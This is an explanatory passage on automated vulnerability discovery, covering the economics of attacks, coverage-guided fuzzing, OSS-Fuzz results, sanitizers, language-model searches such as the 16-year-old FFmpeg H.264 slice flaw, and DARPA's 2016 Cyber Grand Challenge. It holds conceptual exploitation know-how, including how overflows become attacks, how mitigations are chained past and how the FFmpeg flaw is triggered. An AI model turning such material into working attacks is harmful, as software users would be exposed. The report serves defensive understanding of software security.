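# Automated vulnerability discovery as a test of software security against stronger attackers

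## Software vulnerabilities and the scarcity of skilled attackers

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner forbids, such as revealing private data or running the attacker's own code. Automated vulnerability discovery means using programs, rather than human experts, to find such flaws. Tools for this have existed for decades, but finding the most serious vulnerabilities and turning them into working attacks long depended on a small number of skilled people. Much of the world's software was secure only because none of them had looked at it. Programs that search faster, more cheaply or with better methods can therefore distinguish well-built software from software that had only escaped attention.

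Software flaws are common. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of secret vulnerabilities, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and ten to a hundred times fewer after thorough review. At those rates, a well-reviewed program of a million lines would still contain 30 to 2,000 bugs, though most of them would not affect security.

### From a coding mistake to an attack

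A photo viewer might display captions stored inside image files. The programmer sets aside a 64-byte buffer (a fixed stretch of memory) to hold the caption, and the code copies in the whole caption without checking its length. Ordinary captions fit, so the mistake can go unnoticed for years.

Suppose a program copies an image's caption into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. If the caption is 5,000 bytes long, the first 64 bytes fill the buffer and the rest overwrite adjacent memory. That memory can include the return address, which determines where the processor resumes after the copying is done. If it does, the processor tries to resume at a meaningless location, and the operating system stops the program. This is a buffer overflow, a type of memory-safety bug. Such bugs let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs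 and watches for crashes, can find this bug without being programmed to recognize captions.

To turn a crash into an attack, an attacker needs an exploit, which is an input or program that turns a vulnerability into a gain for the attacker. Here it would be a caption whose excess bytes send the processor somewhere useful to the attacker instead of somewhere meaningless. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) stress in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that a crashing input may give no useful control, useful control may not yield a reliable exploit, and an exploit that works on a test machine may fail against a hardened target. Ablon and Bogart also mention overflows that no path through the program reaches.

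Some of this difficulty is deliberate. A mitigation is a protection that leaves the bug in place but makes it harder or impossible to exploit. For example, a program can keep a secret number next to the return address and check it before returning. An overflow that reaches the address also overwrites the number, and the program shuts down. Operating systems also shuffle the locations of code in memory so that an attacker doesn't know which address to target. Getting past protections like these often takes a second vulnerability that leaks the missing information, which is one reason serious exploits tend to chain several flaws together. Some mitigations only make exploitation tedious (friction), while others block a step outright (hard barriers). This difference matters more when the attacker is a machine, because machines don't tire.

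A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. For the photo viewer, one line that limits the copy to 64 bytes is enough. While the software's maintainers do not know about the flaw, it is called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to fix it. After disclosure or a patch, it becomes an N-day on every system that has not updated. In the lecture slides *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, Davidson calls the period when attackers can exploit a flaw the "window of vulnerability" and puts it at days to months. It can be longer. *SoK*, a survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) of what language models can do in vulnerability research, cites evidence that companies sometimes need over half a year to install a fix for client software on nine in ten of their computers.

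People who find a zero-day and want it fixed usually follow coordinated disclosure, which means they report it privately and publish the details only after a patch is released or a deadline passes. The deadline is often 90 days.

### Why so few people were looking

DARPA (2016), the US Defense Department's research agency, described the search for software bugs as "effectively artisanal". Its example was Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software of an estimated half a million web servers, which went unnoticed for nearly two and a half years.

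Exploit development took a long time to learn and required oddly specific knowledge. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Thomas and Erin Ptacek (2026) recall elite exploit developers who studied how font libraries arrange their memory because browsers use those libraries to process fonts from strangers' web pages. Developers put in this effort because a browser exploit brings money and status, but hardly anyone would do the same for a printer or a hospital's scheduling system. The Ptaceks argue that both good engineering and "a scarcity of elite attention" protected software, and that businesses built this scarcity into their estimates of risk, mostly without knowing it.

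The best figures on the pace of this work come from Ablon and Bogart, who obtained records of more than 200 exploits that one private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. Once it had a usable vulnerability, the group took a median of 22 days to build an exploit. About a third of the exploits took a week or less, and a tenth took over 90 days. The exploits had a life expectancy of 6.9 years before someone else publicly disclosed the underlying vulnerability. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's vulnerabilities. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warns that the dataset is small and potentially idiosyncratic, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how professionals worked and don't measure the whole field.

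Prices also suggest scarcity. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker's 2024 price list that offered $5–7 million for an iPhone zero-day and up to $3 million for one in the Chrome browser. But according to Ablon and Bogart, most of the price of a zero-day reflects scarcity rather than labour, and they think any serious attacker can get an affordable one for almost any target. If that is right, scarcity never did much to protect an organisation that a government had singled out, though it did protect everyone else.

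### What makes a target worth attacking

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple model of an attacker who wants money:

value = (profit per exploit × number of systems affected) − (cost of finding the vulnerability and building the exploit)

If 2,000 small hotels use the same booking program and an attacker expects an average of $10 from each (most pay nothing, a few pay a ransom), the attack would bring in $20,000. A specialist who charges $1,000 a day and takes 22 days to write the exploit, the median RAND found, would cost $22,000. With the search for the flaw included, along with its dead ends, a reasonable guess at the total is $50,000.

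| Cost of search and exploit | Expected takings | Value to the attacker | Installations needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $20,000 | −$30,000 | 5,000 |
| $500 | $20,000 | +$19,500 | 50 |

The hotels are safe when a search costs $50,000, even if their software is terrible, but the same software leaves them exposed when the cost falls to $500. At that price, attacks are profitable even if most searches fail. If only one search in ten succeeds, each success costs $5,000 on average and the attack still clears $15,000.

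The model explains why so much code went unexamined. An attacker has to understand a program before breaking it, whether it has a thousand users or a million, so the work required falls much more slowly than the number of victims. Honest researchers also had little reason to look, since small projects rarely pay rewards and finding their bugs wins little recognition.

Carlini and colleagues gave a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the source code of 200 Chrome browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable. The researchers checked all 54 by hand and confirmed 19, including three of high severity. Using the model cost $270.

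That sum excludes the cost of checking the candidates. Pesoli and colleagues define the cost of a validated finding as the cost of generating candidates plus the cost of validating them, divided by the number that prove real. If we assume, for illustration, that each of the 54 candidates took an hour of a $100-an-hour expert's time, the bill would be $5,670, or about $300 per real flaw, and the expert's time would account for 95% of it. Cheaper search therefore saves little unless checking also becomes cheaper. By 2026 this was starting to happen. The Ptaceks describe a process in which Carlini, who works at the AI company Anthropic, had a newer model write vulnerability reports and then verify them in a second pass, with a success rate of "almost 100%". That account comes from an employee of the model's developer, and it concerns flaws found rather than attacks carried out.

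The model leaves out attackers' alternatives to exploits. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability and 22% with abused credentials. If a stolen password costs $50, an attacker would have little reason to spend $500 on an exploit that gives the same access. The model also leaves out spies, who do not base their decisions on ransom income. Google Cloud found that just over half of the zero-day exploitation it attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 focused on security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network, which are worth attacking for the access they give.

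### Three ways to become a stronger attacker

If each attempt to find a flaw succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If each attempt costs *c*, the expected cost of a success is *c*/*p*. An attacker can raise *p*, raise *n* or lower *c*.

The chance of finding a bug rises with the number of attempts. If one random input in a billion triggers a bug, a tester who tries a thousand inputs has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it, while a fuzzer that tries ten billion is almost certain to see it.

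A lower cost per attempt means a smaller *c*. This won't necessarily uncover anything new in a program that people already search heavily. The main effect is that the hotels' booking system, which nobody searched before, now gets searched.

Better understanding of the code means a larger *p*. For example, a bug might lie behind a check for one particular eight-byte value. A random guess passes the check about once in 18 billion billion tries, so even ten billion attempts would almost certainly fail. Someone who reads the code can see the value and supply it on the first try.

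Real systems combine more attempts, cheaper attempts and better understanding of the code, but differ in which they emphasize. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) credits AI agents with machine speed, global scale and a sophistication that sometimes surpasses elite human hackers. OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service for open-source projects, comes closest to testing the effect of more attempts alone. The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA's contest between machines that attacked and patched without human help, combined many fast attempts with a limited, mechanical analysis of the code. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge of 2023–2025 added language models and is most informative about cost per attempt. The searches of SQLite, OpenSSL and curl test understanding, because fuzzers had already spent years on all three. Anthropic's Claude Mythos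 Preview applied still better understanding, in large volume, to operating systems and browsers with strong mitigations. Repeated searches of the same Firefox code test whether further attempts keep finding bugs or the bugs begin to run out (depletion). Attacks on whole networks use all three strengths, and cost determines how many networks an attacker can try.

### Two readings of a long survival

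A program may be widely used and constantly attacked for twenty years without being badly broken. One explanation is that attackers tried hard and the program has few flaws they could have used. Another is that nobody searched well enough, in which case the program's record reflects the attackers' limits rather than the software's quality.

Human attackers alone could not settle how common vulnerabilities are. Ablon and Bogart saw that two groups seldom find the same vulnerability, and noted that this could mean vulnerabilities are plentiful, very hard to find, or both. Earlier studies of depletion also disagree. Lbath and colleagues cite one that found no clear decline in vulnerability discoveries for mature software and another that found a decline for OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, after years of audits. Yet Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old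 bug in OpenBSD. A falling count of discoveries can therefore reflect the limits of what auditors could find, though one old bug does not make a system insecure.

A stronger searcher can help distinguish sound software from software that has not been searched thoroughly. In sound software, extra search should find few bugs, with each taking more effort to find, whereas poorly searched software should quickly yield old, serious flaws with little effort. A program can also have many bugs but mitigations that prevent attackers from exploiting them. One veteran researcher whom the Ptaceks consulted expected something like this, with agents making vulnerabilities easy to find and layered defences keeping exploits difficult.

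Defenders complicate both readings because they can run the same search first. They usually have the source code, and they can often fix a bug from a crash alone, without building an exploit. If they search before attackers do, a better search tool may make software safer. Their fixes also make later results harder to interpret. When a later search finds almost nothing, the code may have been sound all along, or its maintainers may have recently fixed the bugs.

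Finding flaws before attackers do is of limited use to a defender who cannot fix them quickly. Pesoli and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from finding flaws to reviewing, fixing and shipping the fixes. Attackers can also learn from a published patch where the flaw was, and some AI companies warn that exploits could appear within hours of a fix. Public records do not support these predictions so far. Lbath and colleagues find that disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time from report to fix and from disclosure to attack did not change noticeably.

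Coordinated disclosure may suffer too, since it depends on nobody else finding the flaw while the maintainers work on it. Such rediscovery was rare in the RAND data, where a median of 0.87% of the stock became public in any 90 days. But Ablon and Bogart point out that several researchers using the same techniques could find the same flaw, even a deeply buried one. Attackers and defenders who run the same models are using nearly the same techniques.

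It is unclear whether any defender will run an automated search for vulnerabilities in much of the software that the scarcity of skilled attackers protected. Carlini and colleagues reported each confirmed flaw to the contact address listed by the affected extension. One developer replied and fixed the problem.

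## Continuous fuzzing of open-source software by OSS-Fuzz

Since December 2016, Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed widely used open-source projects every day and reported the bugs privately to their maintainers. The service is free, and most of these maintainers could not have paid for such testing.

Fuzzing began around 1990, when Miller and colleagues fed random strings to 88 programs and crashed over 24% of them, as Kato, Shirai and colleagues recount in *Raise or Check?* (2026). OSS-Fuzz uses coverage-guided fuzzing, which still changes inputs at random but also records which code each input runs and uses that record to decide what to try next.

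### The fuzzing loop

Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set out the loop that these fuzzers share. For the photo viewer described earlier, it would go like this:

1. Start with a pool of seeds, such as a few ordinary image files, and record which code they run.
2. Pick a file from the pool.
3. Mutate a copy of it, for example by flipping a bit or changing a byte.
4. Run the viewer on the copy.
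5. If the viewer crashes or makes some other detectable error, save the copy and report it.
6. If there was no error but the copy reached code that no earlier file had reached, add it to the pool. Otherwise throw it away.
7. Return to step 2 until time runs out.

Most of the method's power comes from step 6. Suppose the viewer reads a caption only if the file has a specific four-byte marker in the right place. Four bytes can take 256⁴ values, so blind guessing takes about 4.3 billion tries on average. But if the viewer checks the marker one byte at a time, a file with the correct first byte reaches new code, the check on the second byte, so the fuzzer keeps the file and mutates it further. Once the fuzzer is changing the right byte, each one takes about 256 tries on average, or 1,024 for all four.

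In practice the fuzzer also has to pick the right position. If the file is 100 bytes long and each try sets one random byte to a random value, each correct byte takes about 25,600 tries. The whole marker takes about 102,000, assuming the fuzzer always works from the file that has matched the most bytes so far. At a thousand runs per second, that is under two minutes, while blind guessing would take about 50 days.

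Feedback also helps a fuzzer pass the eight-byte check mentioned earlier. If the program checks one byte at a time, the fuzzer needs about 2,000 tries at the right positions. If the program compares all eight bytes in a single step, a file with seven correct bytes reaches no more code than a file with none, so the fuzzer has to guess all eight at once. Some fuzzers get around this by recording the values that a program compares.

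### How sanitizers confirm a bug

A fuzzer also needs a way to detect errors. Crashes are easy to spot, but many memory errors don't cause one. If a caption overruns its buffer by two bytes and those bytes land in unused memory, the viewer keeps running normally.

Developers make such errors visible by building checks called sanitizers into a test version of the program, which stop it as soon as it breaks a rule. AddressSanitizer catches reads and writes outside the memory a program may use. MemorySanitizer catches the use of memory before the program has stored a value in it. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches errors such as integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. ThreadSanitizer catches data races, where parts of a program that run at the same time access the same data without coordination.

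A sanitizer is an almost perfect automatic check because it detects an error that actually happened. A person who suspects an overflow from reading the code might have overlooked a length check somewhere else. A sanitizer report comes with an input that triggered the error, and the maintainer can usually reproduce the error by running that input again. Searches with language models also use sanitizers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that all 112 bugs an Anthropic model reported in the Firefox browser were real. For memory-safety bugs, a sanitizer removes much of the validation work that Pesoli and colleagues warned about.

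A real bug can still be unimportant. Ding and Le Goues found that 52% of OSS-Fuzz bugs belonged to types that mainly make a program crash, hang or run out of memory. Only 2% were buffer overflow writes, which can let an attacker run code. They also found that 13% of the bugs were flaky, meaning the same input did not reliably trigger them.

### What OSS-Fuzz has found

To join OSS-Fuzz, a project's developers supply build instructions and at least one harness, a small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the software. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge later used the same format for its tasks. OSS-Fuzz normally rebuilds the project once a day and fuzzes the new version. When it finds a crash, it checks for duplicates, shrinks the input as far as possible while still triggering the crash, and searches past versions for the change that introduced the bug. The bug report stays private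 until 30 days after a patch or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first.

Five months after the launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, reported that the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day. It covered 47 projects and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. Ten trillion inputs a day is about 116 million per second. At that rate, blind guessing would pass the four-byte check in under 40 seconds on average, but the eight-byte check would take about 5,000 years, so even at Google's volume a fuzzer needs feedback to get past a check that large.

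By May 2025, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to the newest totals in its repository. Kato and colleagues count 1,320 projects as of August 2025.

OSS-Fuzz tends to find bugs most often just after a project joins. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects. OSS-Fuzz found a bug in 36% of projects in the first session and in 20% in the second. The rate fell below 5% by the 26th session and then settled around a median of 2.19%. At that rate, a project with one session a day would still have about eight sessions a year that find a bug.

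The high initial rate of discovery suggests that many of these projects had not been searched for bugs before. The lower rate that followed is harder to interpret because the software keeps changing. Kato and colleagues cite a study in which 77% of OSS-Fuzz bugs were recent additions to the code. A steady rate of discovery can therefore mean that developers add bugs about as fast as the fuzzers find them, rather than that many old bugs remain. Shirai and colleagues also found that coverage had risen in 52% of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 21% of those that did not. This fits the idea that fuzzers find bugs when they reach code they had not run before, whether that code is old or new.

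Estimates of how quickly OSS-Fuzz finds bugs differ widely. Ding and Le Goues analysed 23,907 bugs reported by October 2020 and found a median of 5 days from a bug's introduction to its detection. Kato and colleagues cite another study of OSS-Fuzz with a median of 324 days from introduction to fix, even though the fix usually came within about two days of detection. The difference may come partly from how researchers date a bug's introduction. Ding and Le Goues relied on the range of changes that OSS-Fuzz had identified, which probably cannot include changes made before a project joined the service.

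Across the studies, maintainers usually act fast once they have a report. In Ding and Le Goues's data, the median time to a fix was 5.3 days, and 90% of the fixes arrived within the 90-day deadline. However, 22% of the bugs were still unfixed when the researchers collected the data, and those had been open for a median of 437 days.

### The cost of finding one more bug

Google could add machines when discoveries slow down. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what the extra machines would achieve. They fuzzed almost 300 open-source programs with two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, for more than four years of processor time in total. They simulated larger fleets by treating two machines as one running twice as fast and rescaling the times in their data.

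They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. In one set of programs with known vulnerabilities, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Finding more bugs in the same amount of time takes far more machines, because each additional bug requires multiplying their number, for example by two.

The reason lies in how hard the different bugs are to hit. If bug *i* has probability *pᵢ* of being triggered by any one input, the expected number of bugs found after *n* inputs is

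S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

This adds up each bug's chance of being hit at least once in *n* attempts. If all the bugs were equally easy to hit, a moderate increase in *n* would find nearly all of them. Böhme and Falk argue that real bugs roughly follow a power law, with a few very easy to hit and a great many extremely hard to hit.

For example, suppose one input in a million triggers the easiest bug in a program, one in two million triggers the next, one in four million the one after that, and so on. A million inputs will probably find the first bug. Each doubling after that adds about one more. Ten more bugs require about a thousand times as many inputs, and twenty more about a million times.

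Böhme and Falk apply this to a defender and an attacker. Suppose Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines running for a month. It switches to 2.5 million machines, finds five new critical bugs in a month and fixes them. An attacker running the same fuzzer on 250 million machines would then find at most about five more in a month. With 5 million machines, twice Google's number, the attacker would have about a 15% chance or less of finding an unknown critical bug. The 15% figure may be too low. Five bugs per hundredfold increase in machines works out to about 0.75 expected bugs per doubling, so 15% looks more like the chance of finding any particular one of the five.

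Either way, a defender who searches first and fixes the results gains a large advantage, because an attacker needs a multiple of the defender's effort to get much further. The same law puts a small project that searches alone at a disadvantage. If a volunteer has one machine and an attacker has a thousand, the attacker is about ten doublings ahead, which in the example above means finding about ten more bugs. OSS-Fuzz narrows that gap by running the volunteer's searches on Google's machines.

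The law applies only when both sides use the same fuzzer on the same program. Böhme and Falk assume that machines share their discoveries instantly, so scaling up takes even more computing power in practice than they estimate. But a better fuzzer raises the probability of finding bugs. One researcher they consulted pointed out that a fuzzer that uses the grammar of its inputs reaches more code with a fraction of the computing power. An attacker with a different method might therefore find bugs that the defender's fuzzer would take centuries to find.

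Better timing can also reduce the number of fuzzing sessions needed to find a vulnerability. Kato and colleagues built a model that predicts the days when a project's changes are likely to have introduced a vulnerability, and used it to schedule extra fuzzing sessions. In a simulation with 968 known vulnerabilities, their best strategy needed about 92 extra sessions per vulnerability found, compared with 172 for a simple rule that ignored the predictions.

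### What the fuzzers missed

Fuzzers can only test code that they run. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes audits of projects that had spent years in OSS-Fuzz. One was GStreamer, which Ubuntu uses to play videos and create their thumbnails. In December 2024, after GStreamer had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab reported 29 new vulnerabilities in it. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers.

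Poppler, a library for displaying PDF files, looked much better, with 16 fuzzers and about 60% coverage. But Evince, the document viewer that uses Poppler, also opens DjVu, an old format for scanned documents, using another library called DjVuLibre. This library was missing from the OSS-Fuzz build even though millions of systems had it installed. The researcher found a critical flaw in DjVuLibre, and a colleague built an exploit that could take over a computer when its user opened a malicious file.

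Exiv2 reads and writes the metadata in image files, and vulnerabilities remained in its writing code for more than three years. Researchers tend to focus on the reading code because it is the first to handle untrusted files. But GitHub notes that many services also run the writing code automatically, for example when they convert images.

Harnesses can also become outdated. In mbedtls, an encryption library, Shirai and colleagues found that the amount of code the fuzzers ran stayed almost constant while the codebase grew, so they tested a shrinking share of it. Kato and colleagues cite a finding that about 9.4% of OSS-Fuzz builds fail, and when a build fails, nothing runs. Maintainers who treat fuzzing as a formality may go on believing that Google is protecting their project.

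Even with full coverage, fuzzing can miss bugs, because running a line once does not test it with every value. GitHub gives the example of a web server that divides by 4,312 minus a number in the visitor's request. A fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times without finding a problem, but a request with exactly 4,312 makes the server divide by zero. If two plugins change the same data, running them in an unusual order might also cause an error, but an ordinary fuzzer may record the same coverage for either order.

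Other bugs need more data or time than a fuzzer allows. One flaw in libxml2, an XML library, needs an input larger than 2 gigabytes, while AFL limits inputs to 1 megabyte. In Poppler, a GitHub researcher found a counter that returns to zero after about 4.3 billion increases. His demonstration took 12 hours, while fuzzers typically stop each run after a few milliseconds. An attack that slow is hardly realistic, but GitHub points out that many vulnerabilities need at least a few seconds, which is too long for most fuzzers.

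Logic errors often break none of the rules that sanitizers check. If a photo site lets one user open another user's private album, every memory access may be valid. A fuzzer can find some logic errors if developers give it a way to recognise a wrong answer. In 2017, for example, Chang and colleagues reported that fuzzing had found an arithmetic error in OpenSSL. But someone has to define the right answer, and for a rule such as who may see which album, that requires knowing what the site's owner intended.

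### A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg

FFmpeg, a library for reading and writing video, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's code for H.264, a widely used video format.

H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighboring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. FFmpeg therefore keeps a table of every block's slice number.

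Each entry in the table has 16 bits, so it can hold a number from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535, which marks "no slice here". The counter that numbers the slices has 32 bits and no upper limit, so it can also reach 65,535.

This does no harm in an ordinary video, which has only a few slices per frame. For example, a block in slice 3 at the left edge of the picture has no neighbour to its left, so the table contains 65,535 for that position. Since 3 and 65,535 differ, FFmpeg correctly ignores the missing neighbour.

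An attacker can make a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0 to 65,535. FFmpeg also uses 65,535 as the marker for a missing neighbour. When it processes a block at the edge of the last slice, the slice number matches the marker, so FFmpeg treats the missing neighbour as a real block and writes outside the memory set aside for the picture.

Carlini and colleagues trace the choice of marker to 2003, when FFmpeg's developers first added H.264 support. It became a vulnerability in 2010, when the developers reorganised the code. Carlini and colleagues say that every fuzzer and human reviewer missed it after that.

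The fuzzing loop suggests why. Ordinary videos already run the code that compares slice numbers, so a coverage report would show it as covered. A frame with 40,000 slices is much closer to triggering the flaw than a frame with four, but it reaches little or no new code, so the fuzzer is unlikely to keep it. Some fuzzers also keep inputs that run the same code more often, but they measure repetition in coarse steps that stop far below 65,536. The fuzzer would have to produce tens of thousands of valid slices largely by luck, whereas someone reading the code can notice that the counter can hold larger values than the table's entries and check what happens at the limit.

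The flaw lets an attacker write only a few bytes out of bounds, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. They spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, which also found several other vulnerabilities, and AddressSanitizer had produced no false positives. They do not compare this with what $10,000 of extra fuzzing would have found, but more of the same fuzzing would probably have been little help in finding this flaw.

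### Harnesses and patches written by language models

Language models can also help fuzzers reach more code. In August 2023, Google created a system in which a model writes new harnesses for projects in OSS-Fuzz. By November 2024, it had helped find 26 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*. One of them had been in OpenSSL for about two decades. The model's harness only had to direct an ordinary fuzzer at code that earlier harnesses had missed, so the model did not need to spot the flaw itself.

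Google divided the work into five steps: drafting a harness, making it compile, fixing errors that appear when it runs, running it for longer and investigating the crashes, and fixing the vulnerabilities. In 2024 the model handled only the first two. Human review still mattered because a badly written harness can cause a crash, for instance by calling a function in a way the actual program never does. The sanitizer would then report a real memory error that doesn't endanger the software's users. SC Media reported that Google planned to reduce the need for this review and eventually have the system report vulnerabilities to maintainers automatically.

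Google turned to the fifth step in July 2026, when *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that OSS-Fuzz would pass the details of a crash and the relevant source code to CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. CodeMender looks for the root cause and writes a patch. The system then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes on the same input and still passes its other tests. If the patch passes these checks, OSS-Fuzz attaches it to its report.

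So far the service covers only memory-safety vulnerabilities in C or C++ programs. Google's engineers review each patch while the service is in beta. Projects can opt out, and Google sends nothing to those that restrict AI-written code. Google adopted these precautions because maintainers had complained about receiving many AI-generated patches that took more time to review than they saved.

Checking that a bug exists is easier than checking that a patch has removed it. A single crashing input proves the bug exists, but after a patch stops that input from crashing the program, other inputs may still crash it. In FFmpeg, a patch that rejected only frames with exactly 65,536 slices would stop one attack file but leave the program vulnerable to a frame with 65,537. The tests might not catch this, so someone still has to judge whether the patch fixes the cause. Kilian and Ingram do not report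 how many patches maintainers have accepted.

The older data also suggest a limit to how much automated patches can shorten a bug's life. Maintainers already fixed most OSS-Fuzz bugs within days of a report, so patches would help most with the bugs left unfixed. In Ding and Le Goues's data, just over half of those were flaky, so an agent could not reliably reproduce the crashes and would have difficulty showing that it had fixed them.

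## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

OSS-Fuzz finds bugs automatically, but people still review the patches and decide when to install them. The Cyber Grand Challenge, a three-year DARPA project that ended in 2016, required machines to find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. Each machine searched programs for vulnerabilities, proved them with exploits, patched its own copies of the programs and attacked its opponents' copies, and its builders could not intervene once the final had started.

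According to Davidson, who helped build the runner-up, 104 teams started, 28 took part in the qualifying round in June 2015, and seven competed in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Reuters (2016) reported that DARPA spent $55 million on the contest. The winning team received $2 million, the second-place team $1 million and the third-place team $750,000.

Programmers wrote the target programs for the contest and planted at least one vulnerability in each. The machines received only binaries (compiled machine code), without the source code. The programs ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system that DARPA created for the contest. A DECREE program cannot store files and can make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, compared with several hundred on Linux. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that many team members considered this simplicity the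 main reason the contest was possible with the technology of the time.

In the final, a machine could prove a vulnerability in two ways. It could crash the target with agreed values in two processor registers, which represented running an attacker's code, or it could read four bytes from a secret page of memory, which represented stealing data.

### Symbolic execution and fuzzing

According to Team Shellphish, every finalist used AFL, a coverage-guided fuzzer. The leading teams combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and works out the conditions it must meet to reach each part of the program.

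Suppose a program reads a number *x* and makes two checks. If *x* is 1,000 or less, it stops. Otherwise it tests whether 7*x* = 86,415, and if so, it runs a rarely used function that contains a bug. There are three paths through the program:

- *x* ≤ 1,000
- *x* > 1,000 and 7*x* ≠ 86,415
- *x* > 1,000 and 7*x* = 86,415

Symbolic execution gives the third pair of conditions to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations. The solver returns 12,345, and it can get past either check. A fuzzer would get past the first almost at once, but the second would delay it, as the eight-byte comparison described earlier would.

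Symbolic execution is limited by the number of paths through a program. Each additional check can double that number, so a program with 30 independent checks can have over a billion paths. Solving the conditions for each path is also much slower than running the program.

Mechanical Phish, Team Shellphish's machine, explored programs mostly by fuzzing them with AFL. When AFL found an input that reached new code, the machine retraced that one path symbolically. At each check where AFL had not yet taken the other branch, it used a solver to look for an input that would do so. It then gave these inputs to AFL to mutate.

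Mayhem, the eventual winner, used a similar exchange. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) reports that fuzzing found 67% of the bugs Mayhem discovered and symbolic execution found 33%. Brumley, who led the Mayhem team, adds that the fuzzer often found a bug only after symbolic execution had produced an input that reached the right part of the code. Fuzzing alone would therefore have found less than 67% of these bugs.

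### Patching without source code

Instructions in a binary refer to each other by address. If a patch inserts a length check in the middle of a program, everything after it moves, and a jump to an old address now leads to the wrong instruction.

Mechanical Phish had two ways around this. One left the original code in place but replaced an instruction with a jump to new code elsewhere, which made the check and jumped back. The other disassembled the whole program, replaced addresses with labels, inserted the check and reassembled everything with new addresses. Trail of Bits, a security company that entered the qualifier, used a third method. The company's *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) explains that its machine translated each binary into LLVM, an intermediate language that compilers use, added checks there and compiled the result again.

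A patch could fix one bug, as the length limit in the photo viewer does, or harden the whole program, for example by checking every return address. Trail of Bits' machine found vulnerabilities in 65 of the qualifier's 131 programs but successfully patched 94, because its hardening also covered flaws it had not found. But a hardened program has to perform the extra checks whenever it runs.

### When a patch costs more than an attack

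In the final, each machine received a score for each program in each round:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

*House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) explains the three terms. Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched program lost functions, slowed down or used more memory, although the first 5% of extra time or memory carried no penalty. Security was 2 if no opponent exploited the program in that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus a sixth for each opponent, out of six, that the machine exploited. Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, so it scored zero for that round, and opponents could download and study the patch.

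Suppose a program is in play for ten rounds, and the machine defending it has no exploit of its own:

| What happens | Points over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| No patch, no attack | 2,000 |
| Perfect patch | 1,800 |
| No patch, successful attack in every round | 1,000 |
| Patch that stops all attacks but halves availability | 900 |
| Patch that breaks the program | 0 |

A patch that halves availability is thus worse than an attack that succeeds in every round. Even a perfect patch lowers the score by 200 points if nobody was attacking. Each successful attack lowers it by 100, so the patch has to prevent more than two to raise the score overall.

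Trail of Bits missed the final because its patches slowed programs down too much. The qualifier used a similar scoring formula, and by the company's own measurements its machine scored 106, enough for second place. The official score was 21.36, which put it ninth. Its patched programs used a median of 76% more processor time, while the company's own tests of its slowest patching method had shown 33% more. DARPA had kept its measuring tools secret to prevent gaming, and the company had focused on reducing memory use.

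The organisers wanted the performance penalty to favour targeted patches over general hardening. But the programs were so small that almost any change looked like a large increase in resource use, so the organisers padded each one with a PDF file and an unnecessary calculation on that file. Some teams noticed that they could delete the padding and use the freed resources for hardening. As a result, many patched programs used fewer resources than the originals.

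### The final

The final ran for 96 rounds in just over nine hours, according to the archive in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. In the table below, the scores and the numbers of exploited programs come from Team Shellphish, and the effects of patching come from Davidson. In *the only winning move*, the security researcher fuzyll (2016) calculated the score of a hypothetical machine that did nothing.

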